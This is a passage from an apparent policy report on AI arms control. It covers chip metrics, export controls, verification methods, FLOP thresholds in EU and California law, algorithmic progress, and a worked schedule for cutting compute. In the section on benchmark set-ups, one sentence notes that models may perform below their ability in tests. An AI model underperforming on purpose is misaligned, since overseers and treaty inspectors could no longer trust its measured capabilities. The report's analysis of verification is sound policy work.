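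American export rules measure chips by *total processing performance*, or TPP. This is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, so its TPP is the same.

Most chips follow this pattern, so the two units usually agree. They differ for a chip that is unusually fast at one number length, because the export rules use the chip's highest score across all number lengths. Suppose a chip matches the H100 at 8 bits but performs 6,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. It would count as one H100-equivalent, but its TPP would be 24,000, about one and a half times the H100's.

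The choice of what to measure had large effects when the United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. The first rule covered chips that reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and then the H800, which had the processing power of the A100 and H100 but slower links.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link between chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
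|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |

These chips were legal and good enough for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the United States dropped the test for link speed and added one for processing power per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the licensing threshold of 2,400. The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's processing power, but its memory was faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and partly relaxed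 its controls later that year.

A ceiling on total computing power would remove some of the incentive to design chips like these. Export rules exempt a chip just below their threshold, whereas under a ceiling an H20 would still count as 0.15 H100-equivalents. But that number would understate the H20's value for inference. The gap between computing power and inference capacity is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

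START I had a similar problem. A warhead count alone was a poor measure of how much a missile could lift, so the treaty limited throw-weight separately. An AI agreement could set one ceiling for processing power and another for total memory speed. The parties would also need a commission to decide how much each new chip counts toward those ceilings. It would be busier than START I's commission because new chips appear every year.

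### A ceiling that was never applied

The nearest thing to a national ceiling on AI chips came from the United States alone. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Limit on advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany | None |
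| Most other countries, including India, Poland and Israel | 790 million TPP per country from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost no sales |

There were several ways to exceed the limit of 50,000. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allocation. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allocation, and a company that met American security standards could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years. Approved American cloud companies could also build in countries in the middle group, but had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries.

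The framework had several parts of a reduction treaty, including a common unit, a counting rule and a fixed period, but it had no baseline declaration. The allocation was measured in TPP, so more powerful chips would have used it up faster. The limits applied to new purchases and did not cover chips already in a country, so the framework could slow a country's growth but not make it cut anything. The United States could count chips when it licensed their export, so it did not need inspectors to count deliveries.

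Nobody had asked the countries in the middle group for their consent, and some resented the rule. The European Commission objected to it because it capped purchases by seventeen EU members and left the other ten free to buy. The Trump administration withdrew the framework two days before it was due to apply, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation" (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*). The allocations therefore show that a government can write a ceiling for chips, but not whether countries would have kept to it.

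### One chip, many uses

An SS-20 missile had no civilian use, but a data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train a new model and analyse intelligence for the military in the same week.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a civilian use does not by itself prevent arms control. In their account, the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, but if the technology is also widespread, that access exposes much more than the violation they are looking for. Agreements are hardest when a technology has both problems, as AI chips do.

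Alan Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) applies this concern to large AI models, using the INF Treaty as its case study. Hickey finds ambiguity at four points: what goes into a model, what it can do, what a system built on it is for, and where that system is deployed. At any of these points, a state may mistake a rival's civilian project for a military one. Among other remedies, Hickey proposes restricting particular weapon platforms that use AI, which inspectors might be able to recognise. Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by a 20-centimetre difference in the length of a stage, but a chip has no comparable feature that shows what it is being used for.

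Reducing the total number of chips avoids part of this problem. The INF Treaty banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, so nobody had to look inside the warhead. If a treaty limits all AI chips, inspectors do not have to separate hospital work from military work, but hospitals lose chips too. Any exemption would bring the problem back, as happened when the Soviet Union claimed that the CFE Treaty did not cover tanks in naval units.

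Counting chips also reveals less than monitoring their use. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) traces the conflict between proving compliance and exposing weaknesses through interwar arms competition among the great powers, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991. An inspector who counts chips learns the location and size of a country's data centres, which is useful to an enemy planning an attack. An inspector who checks what the chips are doing may also learn about models, code and military projects. The United States and Russia accepted the first kind of exposure in New START, which gave each side the other's missile locations but allowed covers over the warheads.

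### Other people's property

The governments in the four arms treaties owned the weapons they agreed to destroy, whereas most AI chips belong to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

If the US government ordered owners to destroy their chips, it would probably have to compensate them. A million H100s would cost $34 billion at their original price, and newer chips with the same total computing power would still cost many billions. The GAO estimated the cost of American compliance with the CFE Treaty at $134 million over three years. Switching chips off or moving them to monitored storage would be cheaper than destroying them, but a party could reverse either step much faster than it could replace destroyed chips.

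The parties would also have to decide which country's total each chip counts toward. For example, an American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese customer. Counting by territory would leave its chips out of both countries' totals, counting by owner would assign them to the United States, and counting by user would assign them to China. The CFE Treaty mostly counted by territory. The INF Treaty counted by owner, which left out the SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to Eastern European countries. An AI agreement between only two parties would need a rule for chips in third countries from the start.

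### Chips outside the declaration

Nobody outside the industry has an exact count of the world's AI chips. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have a range of about a factor of two, and Epoch does not subtract retired chips.

The figures for chips smuggled into China despite American export controls are much less certain. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Beijing might know where these chips are and declare them, but an outsider checking the declaration would start with an estimate whose upper end is more than five times its lower end.

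Trade records can narrow the range. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors with a chipmaker's sales records could make the same comparison for each delivery and ask the buyer to show them the chips. A register that began at the factory would make this routine for new chips. Older chips would be harder to trace, because they may have passed through several owners before the register began.

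### What inspectors could check, and when

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that models and their outputs came from the computations a party declared, and that the declared models, data and code meet the rules. They must also confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden large collections of chips. The study covers computing work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

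Capping the number of chips countries have requires only the last of the four tasks and an accurate count, while regulating how they use chips requires all four. This is a strong argument for reducing chips first.

The study proposes six ways to do the work:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Needs research, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Needs research, but might fit existing chips |
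| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Needs research, but might fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Already in use |

The sensors would help verify the computing jobs that a data centre's owner declares. Power readings would give an estimate of how much work the data centre did in a month. A separate set of chips, secured by both sides, would rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. If the declared jobs added up to much less work than the power readings suggest, the owner would have to explain the difference.

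Baker and colleagues warn that a party could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers improve them. The other three methods are available sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose putting special monitoring hardware in data centres and analysing sensitive records, without revealing them, in another data centre that both sides have checked. Their estimate allows for some unfavourable developments, such as developers learning to train large models across many small sites. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

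Meters inside the chips would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them, or five and a half to eight years in all. The circuits need not take up much room. One design would add 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Most of the delay comes from designing something that both governments trust and waiting for chips that contain it to replace older ones.

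The same paper argues that such hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. Preventing a government from interfering at all would be much harder. International nuclear inspectors use tamper-evident seals and cameras, and the INF and START inspectors also relied on making cheating visible and risky.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, think all this effort would be wasted. They say China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would enforce the agreement at home, while the Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They add that China would gain from a slowdown because it is behind. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control.

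The difference between the two legal systems is a serious problem because the verification methods that are ready now rely on people speaking up, which would be riskier for an engineer in China than for one in California. If an agreement began before the technical methods were ready, Beijing would learn more about American compliance than Washington would about Chinese compliance.

The history is less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The Soviet Union left 72 SS-23s out of its INF declaration, but it destroyed 1,846 missiles under American inspection. Russia and the other Soviet successor states met START I's final limits. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other countries knew about Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and lacked the will to respond. Better inspection would not have helped with that, but under a phased schedule the other side can at least respond easily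 by withholding its next cut.

The article also claims that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim, and the authors edited it. The claim is persuasive for weights and talent but much weaker for the chips that supply computing time, since the Diffusion Framework counted and capped them on paper.

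Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools for as long as possible. They point to smuggling as proof that nobody could enforce an arms control agreement, but the smugglers broke the kind of controls that Dodge and Hochberg recommend. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, a third of China's computing power got past those controls, and the United States had no right to go and look for it.

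Whether a slowdown favours the country behind, as they claim, also depends on the terms. If both countries cut their chips by the same percentage, the United States keeps its seven-to-one lead, provided both declare all their chips.

Hidden chips could change that, because they matter more as declared stocks shrink, as in the Plan A example. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. A hidden Chinese stock of 660,000, the median estimate for smuggled chips, would have equalled about 5 percent of that. If both countries halved their declared chips, the hidden stock would equal 9 percent of the remaining American stock, and after a 90 percent cut it would equal 46 percent. A baseline error that both sides could accept during the first cuts might be unacceptable by the last, so inspectors would have to keep searching for undeclared chips as the declared total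 fell.

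## Model scale and capability in use: where counting fails

Even a complete count of a country's chips would not show how large its models are or what they can do. A treaty could try to reduce model scale or capability in use directly. For scale, it could borrow from two existing laws that already count the compute behind a model, but capability in use has no agreed unit.

### Two laws that count FLOP

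The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Neither law limits how much compute a developer can use, so a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still train and sell it.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, even if they discarded some of the results. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of what to count, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)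 reproduces, is much shorter.

| Compute used for | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counted | Counted |
| Later training by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Writing private practice data with a model | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a stronger model that the new one learns from | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Not counted | Not mentioned |
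| Safety tests | Not counted | Not mentioned |

A developer can estimate total training compute in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached, or it can use the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The EU accepts an error of 30 percent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. That is accurate enough for deciding who has to file reports, but it would be loose for a treaty, since a single missile left over at the end of the INF schedule was a violation.

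A great practical advantage of FLOP counts is that developers know them early. They set chips aside before a large run starts, so they can estimate how much compute it will use. EU law requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. Treaty drafters would want to know the same things.

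A developer can also challenge the EU presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it has to supply the evidence. The INF Treaty similarly put the burden of proof on the owner for sealed missile canisters.

The rule for companies that modify someone else's model is weaker. A company takes on a developer's duties only if it adds more than about a third of the original training compute. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each adding just under a third, and together roughly double its training compute without any of them taking on those duties.

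The main problem with using the EU threshold for a drawdown is that the pressure is to raise it. The law targets the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat that as a fixed level of ability. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to moving it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ but requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for instance because algorithms have improved. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models raises the threshold as the field advances,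 whereas a drawdown would have to lower it faster than methods improve.

### The same FLOP goes further each year

The rate at which methods improve is uncertain, but several well-known estimates are close to a threefold gain a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain a year, and a threefold gain from *The Price of Progress* (2025).

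These estimates agree less than they seem to, because *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models, while Epoch AI measured the compute used to train them. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. When it counted only open models, to exclude the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, the decline was about threefold a year.

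Some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale and divided it into narrow bands. For each band with at least three qualifying models of known training compute, the researchers fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median was about tenfold a year, but the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

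MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* counted only models that reached a capability level with less compute than any before them, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16- to 60-fold per year. A reader objected in a comment that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so whatever came next looked like a great advance. The objection seems right for a treaty, because a limit has to hold against the best methods available, and an inefficient model is poor evidence of how fast those methods improve.

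Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the yearly gain at "several times", possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, research restrictions like those in the MIRI draft would also have to cover collecting and cleaning data, which many more people do.

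*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some hope to anyone who wants to cap training. It argues that much of the measured progress in algorithms depends on scale. Its extrapolation suggests that two changes could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023: a switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger runs. Compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year at the time, so part of what looked like steady progress in algorithms came from bigger budgets. Under a low cap, methods might therefore improve more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

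More recent benchmark data are less encouraging. *A Rosetta Stone* also measured how much capability rose when training compute stayed the same, and found a median of 0.4 units a year. On Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which also merges many tests into one scale, capability among the leading models grows by about 0.6 units a year. If the two scales match, a fixed cap on training compute would stop only about a third of that growth.

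The effect on a reduction schedule is easiest to see in *effective compute*, which is the actual FLOP multiplied by the gain from better methods since a chosen date. Suppose a treaty cut the largest legal training run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP over three years:

| Yearly gain from better methods | What a run at the final limit would be worth in today's FLOP |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
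| Tenfold | 10²⁸ |

Only the twofold case produces a reduction, and even there a tenfold cut in FLOP shrinks to a cut of one fifth. In the threefold case, the parties would have to lower the limit by two thirds every year just to stop new models from getting better.

An agreed limit also weakens between signing and entry into force, which took 40 months for START I. With a threefold yearly gain, a training run at the limit would be worth almost 40 times as much after that long. Scher and colleagues expect their own threshold to allow more capable models, perhaps much more capable, by the time any agreement takes effect.

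A better missile design still needed a factory and a series of flight tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a better training method can go straight into the next run. The paper also predicts that AI will automate research on training methods relatively early, so the rate at which those methods improve, which is the rate treaty drafters most need to know, may be rising.

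### Capability from outside the training run

A developer can also get capability from a model that already exists. In *distillation*, a smaller model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Suppose a model with 500 billion weights took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its owner uses it to generate a trillion tokens of worked answers, at roughly two FLOP per weight per token, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A new model with 30 billion weights then trains on those answers and nine trillion other tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the small model counts as 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, because the total excludes the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the larger model.

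Adding the teacher's compute to a small model's total would not work well either. If a hundred small models learned from the same teacher, each could count as larger than GPT-4 even if it had learned very little.

Distillation matters most under a treaty that lets countries keep their old models, since the strongest of those models could still be used to train new ones that stay within the limit. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors approve the methods used in larger runs and could refuse distillation. They would have no grounds to refuse it under a treaty that only counted FLOP.

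Further training might give an existing model a new skill while adding little to its compute count. A run of 10²³ FLOP, for example, adds 0.1 percent to the total for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit for such runs.

The count also does not reflect how long a finished model works on a problem. For a model with 100 billion weights, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The owner can have the model reason at a thousand times that length, or write a thousand answers and pick the best. Each question then takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, still less than a ten-millionth of the computation used to train the model, and the answers may be far better. A ceiling on chips would at least restrain this, because every question requires the extra computing power.

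### Nobody can saw a model in half

Cutting up a tank eliminated it under the CFE Treaty, but deleting a model from one computer leaves the copies on others intact. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Its developer will usually have several copies, in backups and in the data centres that serve its customers. Hidden copies would be harder to find than the 72 SS-23 missiles that Moscow left out of its INF declaration, which were large objects with launchers and crews.

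Developers also normally keep a model's files after they stop offering it to customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back within days because users complained. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A treaty that required developers to delete old models would force Anthropic to break that promise. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the year before, which made the model easier to get after its successors had replaced it.

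A government cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, because it can order a website to remove the file but cannot find everyone who has downloaded it. European law even encourages publication by exempting developers from some paperwork if they release a model under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and pass it on. The exemption does not cover the most advanced models.

An inspector can verify that a particular machine has been erased. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a method for small devices, which they called a proof of secure erasure. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for a reply that the device can compute only if it has stored all of that data. Because random data does not compress, nothing else can remain in the memory. Something similar might work on a data centre's drives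 if the inspector knew how much memory they had, but it would prove nothing about drives kept elsewhere.

Barnett suggests monitoring the chips that might run a dangerous model. This is probably the closest thing to an elimination procedure, because a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it. Inspectors could find the many chips needed to serve millions of people, but running one copy takes far fewer. A trillion weights at one byte each fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and the MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 unmonitored. A country could therefore claim to have retired its best model and still use it in secret.

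### Units for capability in use

If the parties cannot remove models, they might still agree to use less AI, or less capable AI. They would need a unit for that, and there are four obvious candidates:

| Unit | In its favour | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Operators know how many they have | One copy may serve a single user or hundreds |
| Tokens produced | Companies already meter them for billing | A model that reasons at length writes more for the same job |
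| Benchmark score | It compares models directly | It depends on the test and on how the testers run it |
| Length of task completed | It is close to what employers and armies care about | It depends on how often the model has to succeed |

Counts of copies or tokens give weak and strong models the same weight, so a country could meet a target for either by replacing many weak systems with fewer strong ones. Counting chips one by one has a similar problem, but chip specifications allow conversion into H100-equivalents.

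METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the best-known measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's score is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. When the researchers required success four times out of five, the lengths were about a fifth as long. A treaty could specify the success rate. Extending the measure to longer tasks would be harder, because models now often finish work that takes a person a day or more, and testers would have to pay skilled people for many days of work to time them on longer tasks.

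A reduction schedule also relies on adding up the items it limits, so that two missiles with three warheads each count as six warheads. Benchmark scores and task lengths cannot be added this way. Two copies of a model that scores 40 percent are not equivalent to one that scores 80 percent, and a thousand copies may not solve a problem that a better model solves immediately.

A combined benchmark scale also has an arbitrary zero point, as the Celsius scale does, so cutting capability by a quarter has no definite meaning. The parties could set a ceiling on such a scale, but they could not use the CFE method of proportional cuts.

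A single figure also doesn't show what a model is good at. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest combined score of any model, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that it led on mathematics and not on software engineering. A government worried about cyberattacks would care more about software engineering than about the combined score.

### The same weights can score 70 or 100 percent

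OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small interactive puzzles, when testers used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize, the test's maker, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a treaty had capped scores at 80 percent, OpenAI could have used one accurate measurement to show compliance, and an accuser could have used the other to show a violation.

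The adapted result is arguably the better guide to what the model can do, but if that score is below the maximum, nobody knows whether a third set-up would raise it further. Models may also perform below their ability in tests, whether or not their owners intend it.

The Chinese company Moonshot has shown that a developer can deliberately lower a particular capability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the gain, and the released model still scored more than twice as high as the one it replaced. Much of the skill presumably comes from general programming ability,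 which no one removes from a commercial product.

The case has other weaknesses as a model for a treaty. To measure the 90.5 percent, Moonshot presumably had a version that still contained the material, and an inspector would want to know what became of it. START I had a similar gap because it let parties take warheads off missiles and keep the warheads. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot then published the weights of the weaker version in November. The reduction was real on the day of release, but nobody can guarantee that it will last, because anyone with enough chips can now train the model on the missing material.

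### START counted a proxy too

A supporter of FLOP limits or test scores could fairly reply that START I counted attributed warheads rather than real ones, and that both governments accepted the error for fifteen years. By that standard, a rough count of AI might be good enough.

The START count worked because its error stayed within limits that both sides understood. A missile can lift only so much weight, and the 40 percent rule converted that capacity into a minimum number of warheads. Adding more meant building them, refitting the missiles and often flight-testing the result, which took time and was hard to hide. The hypothetical American force described earlier could carry at most about one and a half times the treaty count, and that ratio would have been much the same a year later. By contrast, a FLOP count could be off by a factor of three or ten after a year, and researchers disagree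 on which. A model's test score can also rise by 30 points without any change to its weights.

The START count was also close to what the parties worried about, because a country with fewer launchers could deliver fewer warheads. Baker and colleagues warn that this link may be missing for AI. Inspectors might confirm that a model used fewer than a set number of operations, or scored below a set mark on a risk test, without anyone knowing whether that made the model safe.

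A more cautious rule would follow START I, which counted a new type of missile at the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with. An AI agreement could likewise count every system at the highest score anyone had obtained from it, in any set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra would then count as 100 percent, and so would every copy, as under the INF type rules. The parties could stop arguing about set-ups, and an owner would gain nothing by arranging a poor result once a better one was known.

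A model's highest score so far shows only the minimum it can do. Under START I, the number of warheads tested on a missile was also the legal maximum, because the treaty prohibited loading more. No rule can stop a model from being more capable than its test results show. An outsider might find a set-up that gets a higher score and puts a country over its ceiling overnight, though the country had done nothing. If the model has been published, anyone in the world could do this.

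The rule would also discourage honest testing. A country close to its ceiling would have a reason to stop testing its models, including for dangerous abilities, or to keep the results secret. Benchmark results are easier to hide than missile tests, which cover thousands of kilometres and can be watched by the other side, because a benchmark runs inside a building. Benchmarks also cannot measure further progress once a model gets the maximum score. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored below 1 percent. Eight months later, one had reached 100 percent.

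Copying the 40 percent rule as well could repair some of this. Each system would count at its highest demonstrated score or at the score typical of models with the same training compute, whichever was greater. A large model would then count for something even if its owner never tested it. A small model distilled from a stronger one would count at its test score. The rule would still undercount a small distilled model that its owner tested only in secret, which is what a country intending to cheat would build.

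A rule like this could still help inspectors decide which systems to examine first, much as the EU uses its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If the rule flagged a harmless model, they would lose a few days. A reduction schedule has less room for error, because a party could meet its target in January and violate it by March without changing its models or chips.

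## A worked reduction schedule for computing power

Chips are the easiest part of AI to reduce on a timetable because inspectors can count them best. In this hypothetical example, State A has 100 units of compute and State B has 40. A unit could be any size, such as half a million H100-equivalents. Both states agree to reduce to 20 units each within 40 months, with interim deadlines at months 16 and 28, as in the CFE Treaty.

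### Percentages or common ceilings

Under the CFE method, each state cuts a cumulative 25 percent, then 60 percent and finally all of its reduction liability, which is 80 units for A and 20 for B. The START I method sets the same successive ceilings for both states, here 80, 50 and 20 units.

| | A, percentages | B, percentages | Ratio | A, common ceilings | B, common ceilings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
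| Start | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Month 16 | 80 | 35 | 2.3 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Month 28 | 52 | 28 | 1.9 | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Month 40 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

Under percentage cuts, A scraps four units for every one B scraps, and at month 28 A still has nearly twice as much compute as B. Under common ceilings, A scraps half its stock by month 28 while B scraps nothing, and B then makes its whole cut in the last year.

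A therefore does better under percentages, and B under common ceilings. The difference matters most if the agreement collapses partway. If it ended at month 28, A would be 24 units ahead under percentages but only 10 ahead under common ceilings. A government in A's position would probably insist on percentages.

B could reasonably object that A's largest cut, 32 units, comes at the end, when B has already made most of its own cuts. If A stopped at month 28, A would have 52 units to B's 28, and B would have only 8 units of cuts left to withhold in response.

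The INF Treaty required both sides to meet the same ceiling seven months before they reached zero. A similar rule here could limit both states to 25 units at month 33. State A would then go from 100 units to 80, 52, 25 and 20, and State B from 40 to 35, 28, 25 and 20. State A would have to scrap 27 units in five months, which is fast. But after that, each state would have 5 units left to cut, so each could withhold as much as the other.

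The real American lead over China is closer to seven to one than to 2.5 to one. If B started with 14 units, it would already be below the final ceiling and could keep buying chips. The parties would need a lower final ceiling or a separate ceiling for each state.

### A fivefold cut against a threefold yearly gain

Algorithmic progress lets the remaining chips do more. If it makes each chip three times as useful every year, the gain over 40 months is 3^(40/12), or about 39-fold. The table applies this gain to the percentage schedule and shows effective compute in units of the original chips.

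| | Gain from better methods | A's chips | A's effective compute | B's chips | B's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Month 16 | 4.3 | 80 | 346 | 35 | 151 |
| Month 28 | 13 | 52 | 675 | 28 | 363 |
| Month 40 | 39 | 20 | 779 | 20 | 779 |

Both states meet every deadline, and their effective compute rises at every stage. A's last 20 units provide as much effective compute as about 780 of the original ones. An 80 percent cut divides the stock by five, and a threefold yearly gain makes up for that in about 18 months.

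Threefold a year is near the low end of recent estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses slightly more than sixfold a year, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months from better software alone. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

| Yearly gain | What A's last 20 units are worth after 40 months | Time that offsets an 80 percent cut |
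|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 200 | 28 months |
| Threefold | 780 | 18 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 9,500 | 10 months |
| Tenfold | 43,000 | 8 months |

Much of the measured gain in efficiency depends on scale, so the gain might be far smaller on a shrinking stock. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 2,700-fold of the 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help only at larger scale. The remainder is about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9 percent a year. At that rate, A's last 20 units would be equivalent to only 27 after 40 months, and efficiency gains would take well over a decade to cancel out the cut.

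That is probably too hopeful. Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test, though both took the same amount of compute to train. This amounts to a two- to fivefold gain per year with no increase in scale. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, perhaps because of better data.

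Cutting the number of chips could also slow research into better methods, but A's schedule would leave far more chips than most of that research needs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that the hardware researchers use to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year. On that trend, developing a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A would still have the equivalent of ten million H100s if one unit equals half a million.

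The cut looks more worthwhile when compared with no agreement. If A's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, A would have about 2,400 units after 40 months. With the threefold annual gain, those units would do the work of 94,000 original ones. A freeze at 100 units would reduce that to 3,900, and the cut to 20 would reduce it to 780. In this example, most of the reduction comes from stopping growth, which lowers A's effective compute 24-fold. Scrapping four fifths of its chips then lowers it another fivefold.

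### The months before the schedule starts

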